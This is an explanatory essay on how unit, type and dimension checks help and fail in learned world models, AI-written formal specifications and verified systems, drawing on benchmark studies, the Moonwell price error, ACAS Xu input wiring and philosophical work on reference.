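The rescaled policy performed as well on similar pendulums as on the original one. On dissimilar pendulums it was no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but it still worked over a wider range than the unscaled policy. Pascoa and colleagues found the same with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They scaled its policy by total mass, thigh length and gravity, so the scaling did not account for changes in body length alone.

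*Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith, 2025) uses dimensionless variables in the world model as well as the policy. Both learned from one simulated pendulum or one pole balanced on a cart. The resulting controllers worked across a wider range of masses and lengths than ordinary controllers did. The method requires someone to measure the new mass and length, which Charvet and colleagues consider its main weakness.

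Their paper also contains an error that a dimension checker would catch. It gives the dimensionless form of the angular speed ω as ω√(g/L), where L is the length of the pole. But √(g/L) has dimension T⁻¹, as ω does, so the product has dimension T⁻². The correct form is ω√(L/g), which Pascoa and colleagues use. At the same ω, making the pole four times as long doubles the scaled speed under the correct formula but halves it under the printed one. The software behind the experiments may well have used the correct formula.

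### Missing variables and hidden constants

Dimensional analysis can mislead a learner if someone leaves out a variable. Suppose the stopping distances in the training data include a reaction time of one second, but the learner knows only d, v and a. It will assume that da/v² is constant. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², the true values are:

| Speed | Stopping distance | da/v² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 1.00 |
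| 20 m/s | 60 m | 0.75 |
| 30 m/s | 120 m | 0.67 |

A learner trained only at 30 m/s would predict 13 metres at 10 m/s, when the car needs 20. With data from several speeds, the supposedly constant number would vary, which is a sign that something is missing. Bakarji and colleagues cite earlier work that uses a statistical test of this kind to look for hidden variables.

A hidden constant with a dimension causes a different problem. Suppose the learner receives the speed v and the coefficient of friction μ between the tyres and the road, but not the deceleration. The coefficient is dimensionless and no power of a speed is a length, so a dimensionally consistent learner cannot predict a distance. The correct formula is v²/(2μg), and someone has to supply g as an input. Villar and colleagues list having to supply such constants as a burden of their method. An ordinary learner would not need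 g as an input, because it would learn d = v²/(19.6μ). The 19.6 is the value of 2g on Earth in metres and seconds, so the formula is correct only there and only in those units.

Dimensionless groups can also discard a sign. *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML* (2026) explains that a model built only from dimensionless features may treat reversing the sign of a base unit as an ordinary change of units. For example, a ball at 2 metres moving at 1 m/s and a ball at −2 metres moving at −1 m/s have the same value of vt/x after any time t. A model given only this group could not determine whether the ball's position was increasing or decreasing. Adding the sign of v as an input would solve this, since changing units never alters it.

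### Internal variables without units

The methods described so far start from measured quantities. A world model for a robot may instead start from video or data from many kinds of sensors. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns observations into a list of internal numbers, a dynamics model predicts how these will change, and a decoder turns the predicted numbers back into observations.

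The internal numbers have no unit because training rewards only good predictions. If the encoder multiplied its third number by 7 and the rest of the model compensated, every prediction would stay the same. The model could also spread a car's speed across fifty numbers. Normalised inputs lack units too, but a known formula converts them back to the original quantities. There may be no such formula for the internal numbers, in which case a limit such as "the third number never exceeds 30" has no physical meaning.

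Even models that use labelled sensor readings can have this difficulty. *WestWorld* (2026) notes that the same channel can mean different things on different robots, which is one reason most such models serve a single robot.

*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) assigns units to a network's internal variables. Each variable's "neural unit" is a rule for how it changes when someone rescales the network's internal values. As in physics, only values with the same unit may be added. Networks designed around these rules were more robust. In a billion-parameter language model designed this way, storing certain internal values at 8-bit precision increased the prediction error by 0.009, compared with up to 5.51 for other designs. But neural units don't link variables to physical units such as metres or seconds, so a network could follow all the rules without anyone knowing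 which of its variables represented speed.

Dalrymple and colleagues have the specification use the world model's own terms, which is a problem if those terms are unlabelled numbers. One option is to write the specification over physical quantities that a program extracts from the model's predictions. *FoLaSim* (Gu and Yan, 2026) does this to test world models for robots. Its software reads a robot's joint motion from a prediction and calculates how much torque, in newton metres, the known laws of motion fail to explain.

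Dimensional analysis helps with forces only if the model has some information about force or mass. Two pendulums of the same length swing identically even if one is twice as heavy, so a video of them swinging freely cannot reveal their masses. A known push can reveal mass because it accelerates the lighter pendulum twice as much. Motion involves only lengths and times, which cannot be combined to give a force, so a specification that limits how hard a robot may press on a person cannot rely on predicted motion alone. Gu and Yan also found that four video models failed to adjust their predictions when the physical laws changed but the robot looked the same.

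Another option is to write the specification over labels such as "collision" and "delivered". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes world models that a verifier can check while they are still learning. In the main example, a warehouse robot must eventually deliver a package and always avoid collisions. The verifier checks this requirement on a simplified model the robot has learned. The verifier also issues a certificate of how closely that model matches the real environment, so it can treat a rarely visited shortcut as unsafe until there is more data. The paper is a research agenda, though it cites earlier work in which the mismatch between a learned model and its environment could be measured.

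The proposal does not discuss physical units. The internal variables would not need any, but someone still has to define the labels. Suppose a "collision" means that the robot comes within 0.5 metres of a worker, but the labelling program compares 0.5 with a distance in feet. It would report a collision only within about 15 centimetres. The learned model could reproduce these labels perfectly and receive an excellent certificate, and the verifier could then prove that a robot passing 20 centimetres from people never collides.

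## Can type and unit checks catch errors in specifications written by AI?

Language models can now translate English requirements into formal notation, a task that researchers call autoformalisation. They write temporal-logic formulas, theorem statements in Lean, contracts for programs and input files for physics simulators. Several checks can reject a bad translation, but most of them let some errors through. Suppose a car must never exceed 30 km/h, and the world model holds its speed v in metres per second:

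| Check | What it establishes | A wrong formula that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The formula follows the grammar of the language | always v ≤ "thirty" |
| Types | Each operation receives values it can handle | always v ≤ 30 |
| Units | Both sides of a comparison have the same unit | always v ≤ 30 m/s |
| Equivalence | The formula agrees with an expert's formula in every situation | A copy of the expert's mistake |
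| Faithfulness | The formula means what the author of the requirement intended | None |

No program can directly check whether a formula matches what was intended, because the intention exists only in the English text or in someone's head. Researchers therefore ask people or other language models to compare the formula with the English.

Checking equivalence requires an expert's formula to compare against, and even then the comparison may not work. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) points out that a correct formula may name its variables differently from the expert's, which leaves no common model in which to compare the two. The expert's formula can also be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of Lean specifications for programs, describes faults in 80 problems. In 21 of them, the fault was a misreading of the English. In many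 others, it came from unexpected behavior in Lean itself. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a specification stored two cars' positions as natural numbers and required "lead − own ≥ 0", the requirement would hold even after the rear car had driven through the lead car.

### How many well-formed outputs are wrong?

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) had language models translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) uses 200 physics problems. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for 220 input files for MOOSE, an open-source physics simulator. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system that translates English into temporal logic.

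| Study | Who or what wrote the output | Parses, compiles or runs | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with search and Lean's error messages | 87% | 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% |
| Meadows and colleagues | A physicist with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 72% |
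| Song and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol | 65% | 17% |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Terra | 60% | 34% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | The system of that name | 94% | 28% |

The last column is not comparable between studies. In the two Lean studies, language models judged the translations. Song and colleagues compared each file's equations with an expert's, and *NeuroNL2LTL* tested whether each formula was equivalent to a reference formula.

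Three reviewers examined all 67 of GPT-5.2's statements that compiled but that the judges had rejected, and at least two of the three confirmed 54 as mistranslations. At least 27 per cent of the model's statements that Lean accepted were wrong. One of the reviewers gave full marks to a mistranslation in which any set of matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each must also contain the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library, unlike the textbook, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions and the statement is false.

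The two newer models did much better than the table suggests. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 of their compiled statements. A closer review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attributed only four of these rejections to translation errors, and the rest to mistakes by the judge or defects in the textbook statements. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, nobody reviewed the statements that the judge accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, current models probably translate textbook mathematics well.

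An imperfect judge becomes less useful as translations improve, because a larger share of its rejections are false alarms. Suppose it rejects 10 per cent of good translations and accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 per cent of all translations are bad, 79 per cent of the translations it rejects are actually bad. If only 1 per cent are bad, that figure falls to 8 per cent.

Simulation files are much less reliable. Of the 143 GPT-6 Sol files that ran, 97 (68 per cent) contained at least one difference from the expert's version, such as a wrong coefficient or boundary condition. Song and colleagues ran the AI models with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores. They also compared the files literally, so a correct file in a different system of units counted as wrong. But when they solved a sample of files from three earlier models, 56 of the 63 that differed from the expert's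 version gave results more than 1 per cent off, and the typical error was larger than the correct solution.

*NeuroNL2LTL* outperformed its competitors, but those were older models such as GPT-4o. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports good results overall with newer models, though they often reversed an if-then statement when translating one requirement. For example, "if the alarm sounds, the pump stops" would become "if the pump stops, the alarm sounds". The reversed formula has the same types and units, but it allows the pump to keep running during an alarm.

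Trying to prove a mistranslated statement does not always expose the error. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a function reaches a maximum, meaning that some point is at least as high as every point. Swapping the order of "some point" and "every point" gives "for every point, some point is at least as high", which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean accepts both versions, and both are provable.

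### Sending error messages back to the model

When a translation fails a check, a program can return the error message to the model and ask for another attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the 227 statements with and without Lean's messages, and with no other tools:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | 54 | 203 |
| Compile, and the judges accept them | 45 | 127 |
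| Compile, but the judges reject them | 9 | 76 |

Lean's messages nearly tripled the number of translations the judges accepted, so they are well worth using, but they also multiplied the number rejected by eight. The messages concern only whether the code is valid, and a model can make code valid by changing what it states. The judges accepted 83 per cent of translations that took one or two steps and 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24, so a long repair was a warning sign, although the long runs presumably involved harder statements too. Letting the model look up definitions in Lean's library reduced the number of rejected translations from 76 to 57.

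Error messages help a model less when the language it is translating into lacks the concepts it needs. Lean does not directly support vector calculus or the usual notation of quantum mechanics, so the model has to find substitutes. On Meadows and colleagues' physics problems, error messages raised the share of GPT-5.1's translations that compiled only from 14.5 to 17 per cent. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) found that, for quantum physics programs, most of the benefit came in the first five rounds of feedback, and that the main difficulty for more capable models was getting the science right.

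An AI translator can keep making errors that pass automatic checks even as the checks become stricter. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a translator that produced a file defining a "congruent number" as "True", which compiles but means nothing. After its developers strengthened the checks, the translator produced a correct definition but left out the theorem. They recorded five such failures, and each new check failed to catch the next one.

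Messages from a unit checker would probably have a similar weakness. A model can satisfy the checker by adding "m/s" to the 30 in v ≤ 30 even if the limit was meant in another unit, and the mistake then looks deliberate.

### Unit errors in AI-written physics

*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) tested models on scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. One task used a setting in which LAMMPS reads speeds in ångströms per picosecond. Models frequently entered a projectile's speed as 2000, apparently in metres per second. LAMMPS would read this as 200,000 metres per second, giving the projectile 100 times the intended speed and 10,000 times the energy. Tagging the number with its unit would have exposed the mismatch.

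A unit check on the final answer is not enough. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), the model Mistral Small 4 got 301 of 1,000 unit-conversion questions wrong, and 265 of its answers were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. This is the pattern one would expect if the model turned 250 centimetres into 250 metres. The answer has a valid unit of length, so only a check of the conversion itself could find the error. (The questions came from just four templates, so the error rate may not apply more widely.)

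In *Text2Model* (2025), language models wrote chemical reactor models in Modelica. The paper counts wrong unit conversions separately from unit conflicts within an equation. A wrong conversion may not cause a conflict. If a reactor model declares a temperature of 20 °C as 20 kelvin, every equation that uses it can still have consistent units.

Stronger models may catch more of these errors without a separate check. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted unit errors into partly worked solutions and had models continue them. GPT-4o mini carried one such error through to its final answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was largely unaffected.

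Few benchmarks require models to use unit types. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does, with 200 physics statements that experts wrote in Lean and a library called PhysLib that gives each quantity a type such as Length or Speed. The models had to prove the statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 39.5 per cent when its prompt included PhysLib and 7.5 per cent when it did not. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 34.5 and 2 per cent. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. The results suggest that a model needs a unit library's rules in its prompt to use the library well. They do not show how often models would choose the right units when writing their own statements.

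### The right unit and the wrong variable

One of Li and colleagues' statements can illustrate an error that unit types miss. An object's position after t seconds is 3t² − 2t metres. The statement declares two variables of type Speed: v₀ at the start and v₁ after four seconds. The acceleration is 6 m/s², so v₀ = −2 m/s and

v₁ = −2 + 6 × 4 = 22 m/s

Suppose a safety requirement limits the object to 20 m/s after four seconds, and a language model writes

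v₀ ≤ 20 · meter / second

where it should have written v₁. The formula compares a speed with a speed, so the unit check passes. It is also provable, because −2 is less than 20. The correct formula is false, because 22 is more than 20. The wrong variable has turned a broken requirement into a proved one.

Unit checks catch many substitutions. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives the example of a velocity in place of the acceleration in F − ma. Li and colleagues' statement declares eight other quantities that a model could write instead of v₁, and a unit check would reject all but v₀, the one a writer is most likely to confuse with v₁.

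Zhang and colleagues found a comparable error, not involving units, in a translation by Claude Opus 5.5. The statement was meant to count the essentially different commutative groups with n elements, where a group is a set with a suitable multiplication. Lean fills in some omitted details automatically, and here it used one default multiplication to compare all the groups. They therefore all looked the same and the count was 1, even for four elements, where it should be 2.

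A good way to find a wrong variable is to test the formula on a case it should reject. An object that starts from rest and reaches 25 m/s after four seconds breaks the 20 m/s speed limit but satisfies v₀ ≤ 20, because v₀ is the initial speed. Similarly, *FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for engineering code, counts an AI-written test as correct only if it passes on a correct program and fails on a set of programs with known errors.

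### The Moonwell price error

Moonwell is a service that lends cryptocurrency to people who deposit other tokens as security. In February 2026, a software update made it value one of these tokens, cbETH, at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes Moonwell's own report on the cause, which was that the software had used the exchange rate between cbETH and the cryptocurrency ether as a price in dollars. The correct calculation was roughly

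1.12 ether per cbETH × 1,960 dollars per ether ≈ 2,200 dollars per cbETH

and the software left out the second factor. Automated traders repaid small amounts of borrowers' debt and took their deposits in return, 1,096 cbETH in all. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in unpaid loans.

A unit check would have caught the error if the software had labelled the two rates with their units, since ether per cbETH is not dollars per cbETH. A check that the price fell within a plausible range would also have caught it. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account, says the update did test that the price was positive, but $1.12 passes that test. It adds that GitHub's Copilot (an AI reviewer) and human reviewers approved the change, and that 99.1 per cent of the votes cast by Moonwell's users were in favour.

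The evidence that AI caused the error is weaker. The update listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the faulty code partly to Claude, but that summary is AI-generated. Rekt also blames the AI, but its list of Claude's contributions does not include the price calculation. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism and said senior developers could have made the same mistake. The case is therefore good evidence that a missing unit can be expensive and that AI review can overlook it, but not that an AI system wrote the wrong formula.

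### When one AI system writes both documents

Comparing a specification with a world model can reveal a misreading only if the two differ. Suppose a requirement for a German street reads "limit 30", meaning kilometres per hour, and an AI system takes it to mean miles per hour. The system writes a specification that limits a car to 30 miles per hour and a model of a controller that aims for the same speed. Every quantity has a unit, all the units agree and the proof succeeds, but the car drives at 48 km/h.

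If each writer misreads one requirement in 20, two writers working independently will both misread at most one requirement in 400. A single system that reads each requirement once and writes both documents will repeat its mistake in both for one requirement in 20.

Song and colleagues' experiment shows that checking one AI-written document against another can even do harm. Each model wrote a specification stating its reading of a request, and a simulator input file. A program compared the two and reported the differences, and the model revised the file once. For comparison, the same model also checked the original file against the specification itself, without the program, and then revised it.

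Judged against the expert's version, the program's report helped GPT-6 Sol more than the self-check did, but it helped GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna less. GPT-5.4 mini's files got worse in 35 cases after the report. In 28 of these, the report listed a difference between the file and the specification, and the model introduced new errors by editing the file to match the specification, which was wrong.

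Song and colleagues then corrected the specifications of the three models that had done worse, fixing a third of the errors at a time. The report's advantage over the self-check grew at every step and was positive for all three models by the end, though the differences were small, at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that when two AI-written documents disagree, someone should go back to the original request before changing either, because editing one to match the other removes the only sign that something is wrong.

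### Checks that do not repeat the misreading

A useful check draws on something other than the model's own reading. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes a system in which a language model assigns dimensions to the columns of a dataset. A program then searches for published records of each quantity and compares their dimensional exponents with the model's. The search leaves out the model's guess, so it is less likely to return only records that confirm it. The model can revise its answer up to twice. The system checks only dimensions, so it would miss a column of centimetres labelled as metres.

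Known answers provide another independent check. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, had language models translate 20 textbook problems about motion into a logic for systems that combine physics and software. Their checker solved each resulting formal model and compared the result with the textbook's solution. With five attempts at each problem, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70 per cent, GPT-4.1 on 45 per cent and GPT-4o on 20 per cent. On the six problems that no language model solved, the best attempts may have been correct but were too complex for the checker.

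In one example, an object covers a journey at three different speeds, and the formal model should determine its average speed. The first version was valid but allowed each part of the journey to last zero seconds, so every average speed was a solution. Comparing the model with the textbook solution revealed the error. Engineers designing a new system have no textbook solution, but they can work out a few simple cases by hand before they see the AI's model.

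A second AI judge may add little. Zhang and colleagues required both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept a translation, and Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 that GPT-5.2 had accepted. People checked some of the translations that passed and agreed with about 96 per cent of them. But Zhang and colleagues warn that different language models tend to make the same errors, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

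## What does agreement of types prove about shared meaning?

A specification and a model can agree on all their types and still disagree about what a variable stands for. The networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, have so few inputs that one can count the mistakes that types rule out.

The five inputs are one distance, two angles (the other aircraft's direction and heading) and two speeds (the drone's and the other aircraft's). An engineer who connects five signals to these inputs can do so in 5! = 120 ways. A unit check accepts only those in which every unit matches:

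1! × 2! × 2! = 4

One of the four is right. The others exchange the two angles, the two speeds or both. Finer types reduce the number further:

| What the checker compares | Wirings that pass |
|---|---|
| Storage type (all five are 32-bit numbers) | 120 |
| Units | 4 |
| Units, with separate types for the two speeds | 2 |
| A separate type for every input | 1 |

Going from 120 to 4 is less of an improvement than it sounds, because some mistakes are more likely than others. Few engineers would connect a speed to an angle, but it is easy to confuse two speeds. In one of MathWorks' test cases, the drone flies at 497 feet per second towards an aircraft 43,736 feet ahead, which is moving in the same direction at 60 feet per second. They will collide in 100 seconds. If someone has swapped the speeds, the network's inputs describe an aircraft pulling away at 437 feet per second, and "clear of conflict"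 would be a reasonable answer.

A range check would catch this particular swap, because the drone's speed must be at least 100. It would miss the swap whenever the other aircraft flies at 100 or more, and it would never detect an exchange of the angles, because their ranges are identical. The count also ignores sign conventions. MathWorks measures both angles anticlockwise, but if a supplier might measure either of them clockwise, only one of the 16 combinations that pass the unit check is right.

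Giving every input its own type solves the wiring problem only if the labels are correct. Suppose the program that tracks the aircraft swaps the labels on the drone's speed and the other aircraft's speed. The only wiring that passes the check is then wrong, and the checker rejects the right wiring, which the plain unit check allowed. Real-world types, which record more about each value, have the same weakness because an engineer still has to assign them.

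### Proofs about a model without a Moon

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that the problem is more fundamental than careless labelling. His main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising Moon. The officials who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

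Nobody had proved the station's software correct, but Smith thinks a proof would not have helped. A program and its specification are both descriptions written in terms of a model, and this model did not include the Moon. A proof would have shown only that the two descriptions were compatible, which Smith calls "relative consistency". Logic has a precise theory of how the computer's descriptions relate to the model, but in 1985 he saw no theory of how the model relates to the world. egdaylight quotes a later column by Nancy Leveson, which also concludes that verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

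The model was inaccurate because it omitted the Moon, but the false alarm also involved a misinterpreted variable. Officials received a signal that was supposed to mean "missiles" but actually indicated a certain pattern of radar echoes.

In *Program and Code*, Hähnle answers a more extreme claim, that verification is impossible. He distinguishes a program, which is a mathematical object, from code, which creates signals in a device. Smith could accept this distinction. He considers proofs very useful, partly because writing one forces people to make their model explicit, and he objects mainly to calling the result "correctness".

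### Can structure alone fix what the variables mean?

However detailed a model is, it may fit more than one part of the world, so its structure may not show what its variables stand for. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman gave a reason to think so in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that people know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. Demopoulos and Friedman explain the dispute in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*.

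Suppose all anyone knows about a model is that it has four parts and that some relation links one part to each of the other three, with no other links. This could describe a controller and three sensors, but it is true of any four objects. If one object is named a and the others α, β and γ, as in Newman's example, the relation "their names come from different alphabets" links a to each of the others and makes no other links. The description therefore establishes only that there are four objects. Newman concluded more generally that any collection of things can have a given structure, "provided there are the right number of them".

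Russell conceded in a letter that his claim was "either false or trivial". He explained that he had really assumed people can perceive some relations directly, such as events being next to each other in space and time.

Later philosophers have questioned how much Newman showed. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) argues that he did not establish that structural claims are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other satisfy a theory, which tells us only how many objects there are. On the second, we know a great deal, because we know the exact pattern of relations between the objects, though not which objects these are.

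Engineers are closer to Russell's revised position, since instruments fix the meaning of some of their variables. Once a sensor determines what "distance" means, the model's claims about distance can be false. But as Demopoulos and Friedman explain, if nothing fixes the meaning of the remaining terms, some interpretation of them will make the whole theory true, provided its observable predictions are true and there are enough objects. Much the same applies to the internal variables of a learned world model.

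### Cats, cherries and quarks

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even the truth of every sentence in every possible situation does not determine what words refer to. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe his example, which gives "cat" and "mat" strange new meanings that depend on the situation:

| Situation | "Cat" refers to | "Mat" refers to | "A cat is on a mat" |
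|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Quarks | Quarks | False, because no quark is on a quark |

The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same situations as before. Putnam showed how to construct such reinterpretations for a whole language, so nobody could detect the change by asking which sentences are true.

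Putnam was arguing against metaphysical realism, the view that truth is a correspondence between words and a mind-independent world, so that even an ideal theory might be false. A realist may reply that causes fix reference, and that "cat" refers to cats because cats lead people to use the word. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, whose sentences can be reinterpreted in the same way.

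Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating the argument but rejects its conclusion. A constraint on reference requires an interpretation to obey the constraint, not just to make a sentence about it true. Similarly, writing "v comes from the wheel sensor" in a specification adds a sentence that someone could misread, whereas wiring the sensor to v physically connects them. Lewis admits that a sceptic who keeps asking what the words in each answer refer to cannot lose the debate, but the answer may still be correct.

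Lewis prefers the constraint that some things are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to, because their boundaries follow real divisions in nature. This counts heavily against taking a word to refer to a mixture of cats, cherries and quarks. It would not help distinguish the two aircraft's speeds in ACAS Xu, because they are equally natural quantities. A causal constraint would do better, since only one aircraft's motion changes the number that reaches a given input.

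Most philosophers seem to side with Lewis and Michael Resnick, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*. Resnick argued that an interpretation can make every sentence of a theory true and still fail a condition that the theory cannot express. Others have since defended Putnam's argument, and whether they succeed is an open question. Putnam eventually rejected the argument, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*.

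According to these replies, words have definite meanings, but something outside the text fixes them. Even if they are right, verification is vulnerable to a much simpler version of the problem. If "drone" meant the other aircraft in both the specification and the model, every check would give the same result as before.

### Designations

Engineers can deal with this by writing down what each basic term stands for. Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper on requirements distinguishes designations from definitions. Designations, which come from Jackson, are informal rules for recognising what a term stands for. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* explains that a definition is formal and builds a new term from terms that already have a designation or definition.

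Definitions alone are not enough. Defining speed as distance divided by time helps only if "distance" and "time" already have a meaning, so every chain of definitions has to end in designations. It is best to designate a few terms that people can observe reliably and define the rest. When a term does need a designation, the wording matters. Here are two for the speed of a car:

- **Bad:** v is the speed of the car.
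- **Good:** v(t) is the distance in metres that the front bumper moves along the road during the second ending at time t, counted as negative if the car is reversing. Time t is in seconds since the engine started.

The bad designation doesn't specify the unit, the sign convention or what to measure. If the wheels lock on ice, a wheel sensor reads zero while the car slides at 15 metres per second. Suppose the specification lets the doors unlock only when v = 0. A system that takes v from the wheels could unlock the doors during the skid. Under the good designation, v is 15 and the doors must stay locked. The good designation is also informal, but two people with a tape measure and a stopwatch would get roughly the same answer. Its drawback is that averaging keeps v from reaching zero until a full second after the car stops.

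MathWorks' description of the ACAS Xu inputs gives the unit and the aircraft for each speed, but not whether the speed is relative to the ground or the air. If the drone is 30,000 feet behind another aircraft and their ground speeds are 500 and 300 feet per second, the gap closes in 150 seconds. With a tailwind of 50 feet per second, the drone's airspeed is only 450. If the network receives this airspeed and the other aircraft's ground speed, the input still has the right unit and the right label, "drone's speed", but the time calculated from the two speeds is 200 seconds.

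A designation is still text, so people can misread it. Its advantage over a longer formal specification is that it identifies what to observe.

### Evidence from the world

Smith's example of useful feedback is an industrial robot that picks up a wheel from a conveyor belt. The robot calculates where the wheel is, reaches for the wheel and uses cameras or force sensors to check the result. If its software has confused centimetres with inches, or left with right, the claw will probably miss, and the sensors can detect the miss even if nobody suspected that particular mistake.

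An end-to-end test works the same way because it covers the whole chain from sensor to action, however the values in between are labeled. Lunar Trailblazer never had a phasing test, which would have shown its solar arrays turning the wrong way. But a test reveals a mix-up only if the competing interpretations would produce different results.

For ACAS Xu, engineers could fly two aircraft and compare the five numbers that reach the network with separate measurements. Three of MathWorks' test cases show why the choice of flight matters. Positive angles are to the left:

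| Test case | Other aircraft's direction and relative heading | Speeds of the drone and the other aircraft, in feet per second | Exchanges the test would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone catches up from behind | 0° and 0° | 497 and 60 | Speeds only |
| Both aircraft equally fast | −67.5° and 45° | 1,146 and 1,145 | Angles only |
| Other aircraft directly to the left | 90° and −25° | 955 and 1,050 | Both |

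None of these flights would distinguish airspeed from ground speed on a calm day.

When SA4U infers a variable's type from a simulated flight, it also compares values, but with quantities in the simulator. Smith warns that a simulation is itself built from a model, so it tests the program only against a model, not against the world. If the simulator and the drone's software share a wrong assumption about altitude, their values will still agree.

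Independent estimates, like independent readings of a requirement, help because a disagreement between them can reveal an error. Satellite positioning and wheel sensors measure a car's speed through different physical processes, so a large difference between their results shows that something is wrong. Two dashboard displays that both use the wheel sensor will agree even during a skid, when the wheel speed no longer matches the car's speed.

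Evidence from the world can also fail to reveal a mismatch. Measurements may be too imprecise to separate two interpretations. For example, a yard is about 9 per cent shorter than a metre, so a test that tolerates errors of 10 per cent could miss a confusion between them. The conditions that would expose a mistake may also be rare or too dangerous to create, as with missile defence, which Smith was writing about and hoped would never face a real test.

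Measurements can confirm the model even when the specification is wrong. To detect this, someone has to describe a concrete event to the specification's author, such as a car passing a school at 60 km/h, and ask whether the specification should allow it.

### Where verified systems failed

Smith thought a proof could at best add assurance to that gained from experience in real use. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence that proofs are more valuable than that, but that their assumptions need testing. The study examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that have machine-checked proofs and keep copies of the same data on several computers.

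Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, wrote tests and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They also used a program that imitated awkward but permitted behaviour by the network and operating system, such as duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and unexpected errors. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Nine could make servers crash or hang; others lost data or gave wrong results |
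| Verification tools | 3 | Two could let incorrect programs pass; one prevented verification |
| Specifications | 2 | Incorrect programs could pass |

The study found no bugs in the protocols that coordinate the computers, despite more than eight months of searching. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so verification seems to have worked well where it applied. However, the study covered only three research prototypes and focused on their source code and specifications, so it may under-represent bugs elsewhere.

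Several of the shim-layer bugs were misinterpretations that ordinary types could not catch. When Verdi's server restarted and could not open its file of saved data, it treated the file as nonexistent. If the file existed but could not be opened because the computer had too many files open, the server could return results as if its earlier work had never happened. Verdi also used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, so a client could hide a second command inside the text of the first. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers communicated through a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages.

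One of the specification bugs was a wrong variable of the right type. A test program for Chapar was supposed to check that a photo was available once a post announced it. Instead, it checked whether the post was empty, and this check could never fail because the program reached it only if the post read "Uploaded".

The other specification bug was a disagreement about what "linearizability" means. IronFleet's developers had set out to prove this property, which is roughly that the group of computers behaves like a single server. Fonseca and colleagues expected it to guarantee that a repeated request takes effect only once. Without that guarantee, a client that resends "add 10" after losing the reply could end up adding 20. IronFleet's code did prevent this, but the proof still succeeded after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection. The developers replied that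 their understanding of linearizability did not include the guarantee, and added a comment to the code to clarify this.

Fonseca and colleagues turned this experiment into a general method they call negative testing. A tool disables a condition, an update or a whole statement in the program and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be incomplete. Engineers writing an ACAS Xu specification could test meanings the same way by swapping the two aircraft's speeds in the model. If the proof still succeeds, it does not protect against confusing them.
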